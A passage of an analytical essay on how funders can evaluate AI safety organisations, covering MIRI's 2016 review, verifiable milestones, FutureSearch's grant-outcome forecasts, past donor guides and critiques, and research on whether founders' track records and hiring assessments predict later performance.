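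### The 2016 verdict ten years later

The advisers' main prediction has held up fairly well. They thought Agent Foundations was especially unlikely to help if deep learning transformed the world within 20 years. Halfway through that period, deep learning has advanced enough for an OpenAI model to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, as MIRI noted in June. MIRI now warns about systems built with techniques like today's, and it too doubts that theoretical research will be ready in time.

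MIRI's change of course is weaker support for the other part of the advisers' verdict, that different research was more promising. MIRI lost hope in technical research generally, including other people's, and did not conclude that the approaches the advisers favoured were better. Nobody yet knows which research, if any, will make very powerful AI safe.

The research push that failed in 2020 is poor evidence about either finding. The reviewers had read papers from Agent Foundations, and the push was a separate programme that began after they had finished. At most, its failure is evidence about MIRI's ability to run a large research project. The judgement that MIRI had made little progress now looks a bit harsh, since logical induction impressed a leading researcher within about a year. The employee who defended MIRI in 2025 said that many of the team's ideas had become basic to discussions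 of how AI agents work, though MIRI's staff are not neutral on that.

Open Philanthropy was least accurate about communication. In 2016 it listed the way MIRI talked to people among the main risks, but MIRI's most visible success since then has been a bestselling book. Open Philanthropy also guessed that MIRI would again do good that was hard to predict, which may prove right if the campaign makes governments act more sensibly. The twelve people who read the papers on logic could not have foreseen that. A funder who wanted experts to judge MIRI's work in 2026 would have to ask people who understand treaties, computer chips and Congress.

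## The view that organisations should commit to results that can be checked

Funders need fewer experts if an organisation states in advance what it will achieve and by when. A donor who knows nothing about treaties or neural networks can still check whether 50 members of a parliament signed a statement by December. People who hold this view want organisations to publish such commitments and outsiders to publish assessments that any donor can read.

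One advocate of this view ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small group that lobbied the US Congress. He had earlier spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 American counties, and every competition had a written scoring guide. A rehousing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised, and up to three for enrolling its clients in health insurance. Independent judges scored anything that couldn't be counted, and the totals were public.

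AI safety funders gave him nothing comparable. Nottingham reports in *‘GiveWell for AI Safety’* (2025) that Open Philanthropy declined to fund CAIP, and that he did not know what criteria it had used. He wanted to know how many meetings with officials, press mentions and edits to bills the funder would have expected for $2 million. If someone had told him in 2023, he might have turned the work down as impossible on that budget, or directed his staff towards those targets.

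He had an obvious interest in the matter, but the complaint is reasonable whether or not CAIP deserved the money. His old scoring guides had the big advantage that everybody agrees an apartment helps a homeless person, while nobody knows how much a meeting in Congress reduces the risk from AI. He admitted that research papers have the same problem, since it is unclear who is supposed to read them and act differently. A written guide makes a funder consistent, but the funder still has to decide which results matter.

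### What makes a milestone informative

A milestone needs a date, because without one funders cannot tell whether the organisation is late. SI's strategic plan gave no dates for its milestones. A milestone also needs to produce evidence that an outsider can find, such as a signature, an official document or software that other people use.

The organisation should have some influence over the result, but not complete control. A small think tank can't take much credit or blame for whether Congress passes a law on AI. It has complete control over whether it publishes four reports, but a weak team could do that too, so publishing them is little evidence of its quality.

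Suppose a funder thinks a team is equally likely to be strong or weak. If 95% of strong teams and 85% of weak ones publish four reports in a year, doing so raises the chance that the team is strong from 50% to only 53%, while failing to do so lowers it to 25%. Now suppose that 40% of strong teams and 5% of weak ones persuade a government to adopt a recommendation. Success raises the chance from 50% to 89%, while failure lowers it only to 39%. It therefore makes sense to ask for an easy milestone, because missing it suggests that a team is in trouble, and a hard one, because meeting it suggests that the team is unusually good.

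### A worked example

A hypothetical five-person group wants to "help governments respond to AI accidents". That goal is too vague for anyone to tell whether the group has succeeded. The group plans to write a standard form on which companies report accidents, so it could commit to the narrower goal of having two national regulators publish, by 31 December 2028, rules or guidance that use the form and credit the group. It asks for $600,000, and a donor is also considering giving $200,000.

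The group has to finish the form in time, and regulators have to adopt it and credit it publicly. Suppose the donor thinks money affects only whether the group finishes in time.

| Donation | Group finishes in time | Regulators then adopt the form | They credit the group | Chance of the milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| $200,000 | 75% | 50% | 80% | 30% |
| $600,000 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 36% |

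The first $200,000 buys 10 percentage points, or 5 points per $100,000. The other $400,000 buys only 6 more, or 1.5 per $100,000. A donor with $600,000 would get more by giving $200,000 to each of three groups like this one.

The row for no donation is easy to forget. A donor who funds the group in full and sees it succeed may credit the grant with the whole result, but more than half of the 36% chance of success existed without the grant, partly because other donors might have stepped in.

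The donor also has to put a value on the milestone to decide whether the grant is worthwhile. If the milestone is worth $5 million, the first 10 percentage points are worth $500,000 and cost $200,000. The next 6 are worth $300,000 and cost $400,000, so the donor should stop at the partial grant. The $5 million is the least reliable number in the calculation, and estimating the percentages more carefully won't make it more reliable.

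### Forecasts for 18 proposals

In the summer of 2026 FutureSearch, a company that makes an AI forecasting tool, did a calculation of this kind for real proposals. FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* describes how AI agents searched crowdfunding sites, fundraising posts and organisations' own pages for AI safety projects seeking money. The company chose 18 projects, with requests from $50,000 to $2.9 million, and forecast the outcome of each if it received nothing, part of its request or all of it. The 54 forecasts cost $57 in total.

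FutureSearch asked whether, by the end of 2028, a named outsider would take a publicly documented action that involved some sacrifice and relied on work the project had produced after 1 August 2026. It then adapted this question to each project. For the campaign group ControlAI, a member of parliament had to sign one of its statements. For Transluce, which makes tools for examining AI systems, two leading AI companies or government institutes had to document that they had used its tools in official tests.

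The forecaster also had to estimate the effect of a donation. A donor who asks only how well fully funded projects do will overestimate that effect, because funders tend to pick projects that would have done well anyway.

The table gives eight of the results. The last column divides the gain from full funding by the size of the request.

| Project | Result by the end of 2028 | Request | Chance with no donation | Chance with full funding | Points gained per $100,000 |
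|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | Two safety organisations adopt its participants' work | $50,000 | 16% | 26% | 20.0 |
| Token taxes | An official document cites its policy memo | $370,000 | 41% | 62% | 5.7 |
| ControlAI | 250 parliamentarians sign its statements | $1 million | 39% | 70% | 3.1 |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Two official proceedings cite its journalism | $171,000 | 78% | 81% | 1.8 |
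| GPAI Policy Lab | An outside body uses or cites its work | $2.47 million | 11% | 27% | 0.6 |
| Transluce | Two companies or institutes document using its tools | $1.96 million | 21% | 31% | 0.5 |
| Timaeus | Two outside safety groups use or extend its methods | $589,000 | 46% | 49% | 0.5 |
| Forethought | Two official policy documents rely on its research | $2.9 million | 12% | 21% | 0.3 |

ControlAI had the largest gain of the 18, at 31 points, but it ranks sixth by gain per dollar. Its first $250,000 would buy 15 of those points, and the remaining $750,000 only 16. AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme for newcomers, ranks first on that measure, mainly because it asked for so little money. That doesn't make it the best project, since two safety organisations using a newcomer's work may matter far less than two governments changing their policies. FutureSearch warned readers not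 to treat its ranking as a ranking of merit.

If the forecasts are right, full funding for all 18 would cost about $15.8 million and raise the expected number of successes from 5.9 to 8.5. That is about $6 million for each extra success, which is a lot of money when a success is something like two citations in official documents. This suggests either that most of these projects don't badly need another donor, or that the chosen results cover only a small part of what they do.

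There is good evidence for the second explanation. FutureSearch's *AI safety grant donor forecasts* explains the reasoning behind each number and repeatedly names getting public credit as the main obstacle. Many organisations already use Transluce's tools privately, but AI companies seldom name such tools in official reports. Forethought advises leading AI companies, but official documents rarely cite think tanks as the reason for a decision. The AI Futures Project published its two best-known scenarios before August 2026, so even frequent government citations of them would not affect its score.

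Policy groups have serious difficulty committing to results that can be checked, because an official who takes their advice may want to keep quiet about it. A group could write down its milestone in advance and give it to someone both it and the funder trust, who would later ask the official in confidence whether the group had met it. Other donors would have to rely on that person's word, but the group could not change its goal afterwards.

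FutureSearch left out community resources such as Mox and efforts to raise awareness such as Doom Debates. They did not fit the question because their benefits are spread over many people who take no documented action. A show could promise a certain number of viewers, but a donor would have no common scale for comparing viewers with signatures.

A donor deciding how far to trust the percentages can compare them with those from an ordinary AI agent, Claude Code, which FutureSearch asked the same questions about three of the proposals. Without a donation, Claude put ControlAI's chances at 55% and the GPAI Policy Lab's at 28%, while FutureSearch put them at 39% and 11%. The 17-point gap for the GPAI Policy Lab is larger than the whole benefit FutureSearch expects from $2.47 million. Claude had accepted ControlAI's own count of its supporters, which was too generous under the rules of the exercise.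 But it also found that the GPAI Policy Lab's chief executive sits on a scientific panel advising the EU, which FutureSearch's forecaster had missed. Claude and FutureSearch may still have agreed about how much a grant would add, but FutureSearch does not report whether they did.

FutureSearch contacted none of the applicants, and one of the projects, Timaeus, barely existed any more. Its proposal dated from 2024, and it had since merged into Resolution, Coefficient's well-funded new grantee. The forecast took this into account, which is one reason it predicted so little benefit from another donation. FutureSearch admits that its forecasts give little attention to warning signs that hardly change the chance of the chosen result, so they would be less likely to cover a problem like the theft at SI in detail.

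FutureSearch is confident in the tool because it has done better than standard AI agents on thousands of other questions. At the end of 2028, anyone can count how many of the 18 results came about. The gains will be harder to check, because each project will have received only one amount of money and nobody will see what it would have done with a different amount.

### The search for a GiveWell for AI safety

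For Manifund, a site where donors fund projects directly, Lydia Nottingham tried in May 2025 to estimate the cost-effectiveness of an extra donation to AI safety charities, much as GiveWell does for health charities. Nottingham spent about 20 hours on it and did not arrive at an estimate.

More than 50 organisations were too many to evaluate at once, so Nottingham first sorted them by theory of change. Some try to stop companies from building or releasing AI until it is safe, through tests, audits and campaigns for regulation. Others develop techniques to make it safe, and a third group supports both kinds of work. Nottingham chose to look at the safety techniques, particularly those meant for AI more capable than people, because outsiders find that work hardest to understand.

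That left 13 organisations, including Redwood Research and a centre at the University of California, Berkeley. Only six were publicly asking for donations: the Center for AI Safety, Simplex, Orthogonal, Coordinal Research, Luthien and CORAL. Nottingham could not rank them. Often a donor had only the organisation's own appeal to go on, and perhaps the fact that larger funders had not funded it. That fact is hard to interpret, because a large funder may have rejected the organisation, or the organisation may never have applied.

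Five of the six had fewer than ten staff. A team that small can't produce the studies and monitoring reports that GiveWell expects from a bed net charity, and a funder who insists on them will favour organisations that can afford a reporting department. Manifund also lacked the staff to investigate them all. A few weeks later, Manifund's *The Fox Says* announced Manival, a grant evaluator built on a language model.

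The question came up again that September, when Trazzi (2025) asked in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* for figures such as how much giving one organisation $10 million would reduce the risk of extinction. Michael Dickens, who writes about where to donate, answered that rough estimates were possible, but that people would have to make up the inputs and that changing them would radically change the answer. He still wanted more people to try. Dickens had recently published such an estimate for a test of how AI models treat animals, and one of the people behind the test replied that it had cost about a tenth of what he had assumed. He would probably not have learned this if he had kept the estimate to himself.

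Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy and before that at GiveWell, thought the estimates would also go out of date too quickly. One of the studies GiveWell uses took about eight years from start to publication. In AI, a line of research can come into fashion and go out again within a few years, and a group that works with one political party may become much less useful after an election.

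Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, suggested that evaluators state their assumptions first. An evaluator could say what an extra million dollars would achieve if, for example, governments are willing to regulate AI, and let donors decide whether they share that assumption. This seems the most practical suggestion in the discussion. It would not produce a single ranking, but donors with different expectations should not use the same ranking.

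Manifund's Austin Chen also pointed to incentives. The largest funders can show their analysis to their own donors, so they gain little by publishing it, and publishing exposes them to criticism. By April 2026 Manifund had published one study, on the cost-effectiveness of people who make YouTube videos about AI safety, and had no others in progress.

### Larks's annual comparisons

Donors once had something closer to what Trazzi wanted. From 2016 to 2021 a writer using the name Larks published a long comparison of AI safety organisations every year. Larks read the papers each had produced in the past 12 months, judged how much they contributed, and compared that with the organisation's budget. Larks also asked whether someone with no interest in safety would have written the same paper anyway, in which case the donor's money had achieved very little.

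The method allowed direct comparisons, which Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI did not attempt. The same year, Larks called logical induction a very impressive paper and put MIRI's spending at about $1.75 million. But as Trazzi noted, Larks never attached a measure of impact to the papers, so a reader had to trust Larks's opinion of what the mathematics was worth. Larks admitted that judging groups by past output disadvantaged new ones, but thought that many of them already had enough money to produce a year or two of research, and that donors could assess them after that.

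Larks wanted every organisation to write a short document each December with its main goals for the coming year, its progress on the previous year's goals, and a simple table of income and spending. This is a good answer to the worry that reporting takes too much of a small team's time. If one person in a team of five spends two weeks on the document, it takes less than 1% of the team's working year.

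By 2021 the job had become much harder. The field had grown, and much of the best research was happening inside companies that did not take donations. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute could not share its finances because the university had banned it from fundraising. Larks had also acquired many conflicts of interest, some of which could not be disclosed. Larks wrote the final choice of where to donate in a simple code so that readers could make up their own minds first. After six years of reading papers, Larks gave the money to the Long-Term Future Fund, which decides which individual researchers receive grants.

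Nobody has replaced the series. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, a 2023 survey co-written by Gavin Leech, covers much of the same ground but was not mainly intended as a guide for donors.

### The critiques of Redwood and Conjecture

In 2023 a group of anonymous critics, posting as Omega, began *Critiques of Prominent AI Safety Labs*, a series about organisations that had received more than $10 million a year. Omega estimated that the first post, on Redwood Research, took at least 50 hours of work.

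The critics thought Redwood's leaders had too little experience of machine learning. Its most experienced machine learning researcher had spent four years at OpenAI, which the critics considered about equal to a new PhD. They believed more senior people would have foreseen the failure of an early project to train a model that never described injuries, and spared Redwood some costly changes of direction.

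Open Philanthropy gave Redwood its first $10 million in 2021, when Redwood had little to show beyond its founders' reputations. Redwood had received about $21 million in total, a third of which paid for an office it ran for other groups. For the remaining $14 million or so, the critics counted two papers at academic conferences. They thought the better one was no more impressive than work by independent researchers or doctoral students. Much of Redwood's research was unpublished, and the critics suspected it was weaker.

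Redwood's chief executive, Nate Thomas, agreed that the organisation produced too little and blamed this partly on its management. He said most of its expected value lay in future years, when it would produce more research per dollar. Jacob Steinhardt, who had advised both Redwood and Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI, objected to the method. He argued that it would make any ambitious research programme look bad early on, and that people had warned him against many of his own most successful projects. He also thought the critics had underrated Redwood's chief technology officer, and some of them changed their minds.

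OpenAI's decision to bring in Redwood after the Hugging Face attack in 2026 suggests that Steinhardt had a point, but it doesn't show that Redwood spent its first $14 million well. In 2021, a funder could have asked Redwood what it expected to learn from the injury project by a certain date, and what it would do if the project failed. The argument in 2023 could then have been about whether Redwood had kept to its plan rather than how impressive two papers were.

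The critics next turned to Conjecture, a London company. It had raised about $10 million, mostly from investors, and had grown from 4 people to at least 22 in little more than a year. The critics complained that its leaders had limited research experience and that all its public research together fell short of a single workshop paper, which has to meet a lower standard than a conference paper. They wanted Conjecture to stop hiring junior staff until it had found a promising direction.

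Conjecture's leaders called the post a hit piece. They agreed that their research had been weak, and pointed out that they had already said so publicly, but objected that the critics were attacking strategies the company had abandoned. They also said they could not answer complaints based on private conversations whose details the critics withheld. The critics replied that more than 90% of the post came from public information and their own impressions. But some of their most serious accusations, about how Conjecture presented itself to funders and officials, came from people who wanted to stay anonymous. Readers could not check those accusations, and critics who ask organisations for claims that outsiders can check should try to meet the same standard.

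One reader complained that it was unfair to judge a company that was looking for a few large successes by its early results. Another asked how else funders should decide, since anyone can claim to be looking for them.

Criticism like this can damage a young organisation. The critics advised most people to work elsewhere and funders to withhold money, and a company of 22 people may lose recruits long before anyone corrects a mistake in the post. The critics reduced this risk by showing both organisations a draft before publication. Conjecture suggested a better arrangement, a public questionnaire that every AI organisation would answer. This would be fairer to young groups because it wouldn't single them out, and readers would see each organisation's own account before hearing from its critics.

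The posts were also stressful for the critics who wrote them. A commenter on *Omega's Shortform* strongly disagreed with both posts, but sympathised with the writers over this stress and still wanted more people to examine organisations in this way.

### Manifund's review of its own grants

Funders can also publish assessments of themselves. Manifund gives experts budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 to distribute as they like, a system it calls regranting. In *What makes a good "regrant"?* (April 2025), Richardson, a new member of staff, reviewed six of these grants and named three that he thought were poor uses of regranting.

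Richardson liked three grants: $143,200 for the founders of Timaeus; $37,000 for ChinaTalk, a newsletter that covered the Chinese AI company DeepSeek before most Western media noticed it; and $9,000 for the 2024 edition of Leech's survey. The Timaeus grant had a clear purpose, to find out whether a new approach to understanding neural networks was worth pursuing, and Richardson thought it was. Timaeus had since published several papers and raised $500,000 from another funder, and a founder said that Manifund's money had let it start months earlier.

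The three grants Richardson doubted were much larger, at $550,000 in total against $189,200. Dan Hendrycks, a regrantor, had given $250,000 to a publication run by his own organisation, the Center for AI Safety. Richardson thought that donors who wanted to support the centre could do so directly. Hendrycks objected that the publication was only a couple of weeks old and that an earlier grant of his would have been a fairer example. SaferAI, a policy group that received $100,000, seemed to be growing faster than its inexperienced leaders could manage, a risk it had described in its proposal.

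The remaining $200,000 went to Epoch AI, a research organisation, for a new test of AI abilities. Epoch kept the details confidential, so Richardson could not tell whether the test might help companies build more powerful AI, which was his main worry. Other funders could not judge the project either. Confidentiality may have been necessary, but $200,000 was a lot to give on the word of one regrantor. Manifund could have asked a second expert to read the full proposal in private.

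Richardson called his judgements low-confidence, and Manifund was reviewing its own programme while raising money for it. He also mostly assessed whether a grant suited regranting, not whether the project had worked. The survey comes closest to a proper test, because Leech had said in advance what he would produce for different amounts of money. He raised enough for the larger version, which was to include a polished report for policymakers, but he never made the report and put the extra money towards the next edition. Readers of the review know the report is missing only because Leech had promised it in public.

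## Whether past success predicts success at a new mission

In 2012 Karnofsky wanted SI's staff to have conventional achievements, but by 2016 he put less trust in such achievements. He relied on his own impressions both times, because nobody had measured whether people who succeed elsewhere also succeed in AI safety. The closest evidence comes from economists who have followed founders from one company to the next, and from psychologists who have compared employers' assessments of applicants with how well those applicants later performed.

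### Founders who have succeeded before

Gompers, Kovner and colleagues (2010), in *Performance persistence in entrepreneurship*, followed 8,753 founders of 3,796 companies that raised venture capital, mostly between 1986 and 2000. They counted a company as a success if it had gone public, or filed to do so, by the end of 2007. After adjusting for industry, year, location and the experience of the investors, they estimated that founders who had already succeeded once had a 30.3% chance of succeeding again. The figure was 21.8% for founders whose previous company had failed and 20.9% for people starting their first. (Readers may have seen lower figures of 20% and 18%, which one of the economists, Lerner (2010), in *Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship and Venture Capital*, gave in an online summary.)

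Founders who had succeeded before were about nine percentage points more likely to succeed with their next company than first-time founders, but roughly 70% of them still failed. Founders whose previous company had failed did almost no better than first-time founders.

Important successes are probably rarer in AI safety than stock market flotations were among these companies. An increase from 20.9% to 30.3% multiplies the odds of success by about 1.6. If a funder expects 5% of new AI safety teams to achieve something important, the same multiplier gives a team with a founder who has succeeded before about an 8% chance. A funder could easily lose that advantage by accepting a slightly worse plan.

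Even 8% may be too high, because 61% of the repeat founders started their second company in the same industry as their first. Most of them were doing a similar job again, with contacts and knowledge they already had. Someone who sold a software company and now wants to work on AI treaties is moving much further from what they did before.

### Why success repeats

Some founders succeed because they enter a good industry at a good time. Of the computer companies founded in 1983, 52% eventually went public, compared with 18% of those founded in 1985. Gompers and colleagues therefore split each founder's first result into the part that the industry and year would predict and the remainder, which they called managerial skill.

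Good timing and managerial skill in a founder's first company both predicted success with the second. Founders whose first company had good timing (at the 75th percentile) had a 30.5% chance of succeeding with the second, against 23.7% for those with poor timing (at the 25th). For managerial skill, the figures were 30.5% and 23.4%. Founders who timed one company well also tended to time the next one well, which would not happen if timing were pure luck. However, this link was no longer statistically significant once the economists controlled for both industry and year, so it may mostly reflect founders who stayed in biotechnology or the internet while those industries were booming.

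Reputation may also explain why successful founders succeed again. Founders with good timing later beat other companies in their industry, although founders who had beaten their industry did not later show better timing. Gompers and colleagues think this is most likely because engineers, suppliers and customers prefer to deal with someone who has a record of success. An investor's reputation has a similar effect. NBER's *Track Record of Startups’ Investors Draws Potential Workers* reports that job seekers were 67% more likely to apply to a start-up when a highly successful investor had a stake in it, with the start-up's quality held constant.

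Personal wealth seems to matter less. Repeat founders raised venture capital about a year earlier in a company's life than other founders did, although those who had grown rich could have paid for the early stages themselves and sought investors later.

It matters to AI safety funders whether founders repeat their success because of skill or because of reputation. A well-known founder will find it easier to recruit researchers and get meetings with officials, so past success should carry over fairly well to advocacy and training programmes. But fame cannot make a flawed alignment method work, so a theoretical group with a famous founder may grow faster than an obscure one without being any more likely to be right. An outsider could mistake that growth for progress.

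The same data suggest that a funder's own skill matters most when backing people without a past success. First-time founders succeeded 20.9% of the time with experienced investors and 14.3% with inexperienced ones. For founders who had already succeeded, the rates were 32.2% and 31.6%. The economists could not tell whether experienced investors chose better first-time founders or helped them more. Either way, the finding is relevant to funders in a young field, who mostly back people without a past success.

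### What investors look for

VentureBeat's *Jockeys trump horses in race to secure VC funding* reports a survey of 885 venture capitalists, in which 47% named the team as the most important factor in their decisions.

*Attracting Early Stage Investors* (Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws, 2014) tested this preference with an experiment on AngelList, a website where start-ups look for money. AngelList regularly emailed investors about promising start-ups. Each email described the business, and mentioned the founders' backgrounds, the company's sales or user growth, and its existing investors only where AngelList considered these impressive. In the summer of 2013 the researchers randomly removed some of this information from 16,981 emails about 21 start-ups, sent to 4,494 investors.

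Investors clicked for more detail on 16.5% of the emails they opened. Information about the team raised the rate by 2.2 percentage points, while information about growth or existing investors had no clear effect. Investors who had never invested before responded to all three kinds of information, but experienced ones responded only to the team. Investors who specialised in the start-up's industry responded to the team as much as other investors did. Since these specialists could judge the idea directly, they were probably not treating the team only as a clue to the idea's quality.

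Clicks measure investors' interest in companies rather than the companies' success. In *Shai Bernstein* (Zimmerman, 2015), Bernstein said the researchers were looking at "the initial filtering process". AngelList's information about teams was also fairly crude, and typically mentioned founders who had attended a university such as Stanford or worked at a company such as Google.

The published version of *Attracting Early-Stage Investors* (Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws, 2017) argues that choosing companies by their teams is a rational strategy, but its experiment with randomised emails cannot establish that. The strategy's popularity among investors is also weak evidence for it. In *Human Capital in Venture Capital*, Jackson and Strebulaev (2026) studied more than 100,000 people at American venture capital firms and found that 5% of venture capitalists generated 90% of the profits. Fewer than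 40% of those who had made any investment were ever credited with a successful one.

The experiment also shows how evidence that isn't randomised can overstate the effect of a team's record. When Bernstein and colleagues looked only at the emails AngelList would normally have sent, information about the team appeared to raise clicks by 4.6 points, about twice the true effect, because start-ups with impressive founders tended to have other attractions too. Gompers and colleagues adjusted for many differences between companies but could not assign successful founders at random, so some of the nine points they found may also come from other strengths of those founders' companies.

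### Whether the people or the plan lasts

*Should Investors Bet on the Jockey or the Horse?* (Kaplan, Sensoy and Strömberg, 2009) compared the early business plans of 50 start-ups with what the companies had become when they went public, typically about three years later, and again about three years after that. Only one had changed its main line of business, but the people changed much more. When the companies went public, 72% of their chief executives had held the job since the early plan, and about three years later 44% had. Among all the non-financial start-ups that went public in 2004, 7.5% had changed their line of business.

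Kaplan and colleagues concluded that investors should give somewhat more weight to the business, because a company can replace a poor manager more easily than a poor idea. But their sample included only companies that had gone public, so it left out start-ups that failed after sticking to a bad idea or losing a good founder. In Chicago Booth's *Bet on the Horse*, Kaplan advised investors to back the business except, perhaps, in the case of "raw start-ups".

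Unlike these companies, MIRI has changed its plan completely while Yudkowsky has stayed. When a plan is that likely to change, a funder has more reason to care who will choose the next one.

*Venture Capital Start-up Selection* (Jang and Kaplan, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of team and plan, using a small Chicago venture capital firm's records of 8,815 start-ups it considered between 2015 and 2021. The firm examined 366 closely, scored each on its team, market, product and prospects for further funding or a sale, and invested in 114. The team score covered the founders' skills, passion and experience in business, engineering and the industry, along with the quality of their advisers.

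The firm could tell good start-ups from bad ones to some extent. Among start-ups in its region, 32% of those it invested in raised at least $10 million, compared with 15% of those it scored and turned down and 7% of those it never scored. Its team scores predicted which companies would raise their first $1 million, but in the full analysis they did not predict which would raise $10 million or more, or which would survive. Product scores predicted larger funding and a lower failure rate, and market scores had some power to predict funding of at least $50 million.

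The firm may have already rejected the poor teams, leaving them out of the 366, which would make team scores look less useful than they are. This is unlikely to be the main explanation, since the firm gave the team as its reason in fewer than 1% of the rejections for which it recorded one. Good teams did still help when combined with good products, as start-ups that scored well on both were more likely to raise $10 million and to survive.

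Even the link between team scores and raising the first $1 million is weaker evidence than it looks, because other investors decide who gets that money and they like impressive teams too. The firm may only have predicted what those investors would think. The sums raised by founders from BlueDot's incubator are hard to interpret for the same reason.

The results for products are hard to apply to AI safety because the firm's product score included how customers had responded, and a group working on theories of alignment has no customers. The nearest equivalent is whether other researchers use its tools or build on its results, which works for an evaluator but less well for a group whose ideas concern machines that don't yet exist. The warning to examine the plan separately, even when the team is impressive, still applies to funders.

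### Predicting how well someone will do a job

Psychologists measure an assessment's predictive validity as a correlation, where 0 means the assessment contains no information about later performance and 1 means it predicts performance perfectly. For more than 20 years they relied on a 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, concluded that most selection methods predict performance considerably less well than people had thought.

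The mistake was in a statistical correction. If an employer hires only people with high test scores, its staff have a narrow range of scores, and the correlation with performance looks smaller than it would among all applicants. Earlier researchers corrected for this, but they applied large corrections even to studies of existing staff whom employers had not chosen by the test in question. About 80% of the studies were of existing staff. A follow-up article, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), compares the old and new estimates.

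| Method | Validity, 1998 summary | Revised validity |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| General ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |

A newer analysis of 113 studies from this century puts general ability tests even lower, at 0.23. Some psychologists think Sackett and colleagues have gone too far, because how employers select staff can also distort studies of existing employees. Sackett and colleagues agree that this can happen, but only when an employer hired a small fraction of applicants using something very similar to the test.

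The methods closest to the job itself predict performance best. In a structured interview, every applicant answers the same planned questions, often about how they handled a past situation. In a work sample, the applicant does a piece of the job. An ordinary conversation, which is how many funders get to know a founder, has less than half the validity of a structured interview. A funder could ask every founder the same questions about hiring, budgets and past failures, and score the answers before discussing them. It could also pay a policy group to draft one memo, or a research group to write up one small problem.

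Most of these studies compare people doing jobs that employers already understand, where a supervisor can judge who did well. Their findings should apply well to the familiar parts of an AI safety organisation's work, such as programming, managing staff and writing clearly. They are much less informative about whether someone will choose the right research problem, because no supervisor knows which problem is right.

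General ability may deserve more weight in a new field than the table suggests, because people working on an unprecedented problem have to learn most of the job as they go. Sackett and colleagues note that general ability has long been a very strong predictor of how well people learn, for example in training courses, although nobody has yet rechecked those estimates for the same statistical mistake.

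### What a high rating is worth

Suppose a funder's ratings have a validity of 0.4, close to that of a structured interview, and the funder rates a team two standard deviations above average, in about the top 2%. The team's expected performance is then 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 standard deviations above average, or around the 79th percentile.

The team has about an 81% chance of doing better than average but only about a 10% chance of being as exceptional as its rating, compared with 2% for a team picked at random. For a hits-based funder, that roughly fivefold improvement is worth having, even though most teams with such a rating will fall short of it.

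The 0.4 is uncertain. The validity of structured interviews mostly ranges from 0.18 to 0.66 across workplaces, so the same rating could mean expected performance anywhere from 0.36 to 1.32 standard deviations above average. If the funder judged only by years of experience, the expected advantage would be 0.14 standard deviations.

An unprecedented mission lowers these numbers further. Suppose that performance in ordinary jobs has a correlation of 0.5 with performance in AI safety, and that the rating predicts the second only through the first. The validity then falls to 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the expected advantage to 0.4 standard deviations. Nobody knows the true correlation, but 0.5 is probably too low for someone running a training programme and too high for someone inventing a theory.

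A funder can recover some of the lost predictive accuracy by combining methods. Sackett and colleagues calculate that six common methods together have a validity of 0.61 in ordinary jobs, much higher than any one of them has alone.

### Founders in AI safety

Data on AI safety's own founders would be better than any of these comparisons, but there is very little. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the field's published writing on hiring, found no systematic data on whether leaders and founders are even scarce. MATS reports that 10% of its earlier alumni have founded AI safety organisations, but the figure doesn't cover how many of those organisations did good work or how their founders' backgrounds differed.

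*AI safety undervalues founders*, by a founder who helped build MATS, lists people who started successful organisations while working mainly as researchers, including Beth Barnes, Buck Shlegeris and Yudkowsky. The writer thinks this happens because the field gives researchers more status and money than organisation builders, and because the cautious, theoretical people who worry most about AI are not usually drawn to starting companies. The writer admits to a conflict of interest and to offering less evidence than they would like. The list cannot show that researchers make better founders, because it leaves out researchers whose organisations failed and business people who never got a grant.

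The field is also too small for a convincing study soon. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between 30.3% and 20.9%, a researcher would need about 330 founders with a past success and 330 without. The 50-odd organisations on Nottingham's list have far fewer founders than that. Large funders could still start collecting the data by recording each founder's background and rating the team when they make a grant. Some years later, they could ask experts who don't know the rating to score the work.

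### Basic competence

Some weaknesses damage an organisation whatever its mission. A charity that loses its money cannot pay researchers or campaigners, and the theft from SI might have had this effect if it had been larger. Different people should approve and record payments, someone independent should check the accounts, and the board should see them regularly. Good accounts are no sign of good research, though, so a funder should treat them as a minimum requirement.

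Administrative problems are among the easiest to fix. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, organisations can usually hire finance and legal staff from outside the field. Senior managers who can run a whole organisation and also understand AI safety are much scarcer. A funder can therefore solve a bookkeeping problem with an earmarked gift, as Muehlhauser proposed for the Singularity Institute, but a team with no one able to manage it may stay that way for years.

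Staff turnover is harder to interpret. More than a quarter of the companies Kaplan and colleagues studied had replaced their chief executive by the time they went public, and SI's administration improved quickly after Muehlhauser took over. A board's decision to replace one weak manager may be a good sign. It is more worrying if several able researchers leave within a year, particularly if they give similar reasons. A funder should speak to some of those who left, since current staff have a reason to be tactful.

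Finished projects are harder to fake than a good interview. A funder can list everything an organisation said it would do over the past two or three years and find out what happened to each item. The funder shouldn't expect every project to have been completed as planned, because a research group that never abandons anything is probably ignoring bad news. Yudkowsky may well have been right to drop his programming language, Flare. But a competent group should be able to say when it stopped a project, what it had learned by then, and what the people working on it did next.

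## Whether staff can judge their own rationality

A young group with few finished projects may ask funders to trust it on the grounds that its people reason unusually well. SI's supporters often implied this in 2012. If the claim is true, it matters a great deal, because a group working on an unprecedented problem gets few outside corrections and has to rely on its own judgement. But a group that believes this about itself may also ignore the few corrections it gets.

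### How confidence can protect a mistake

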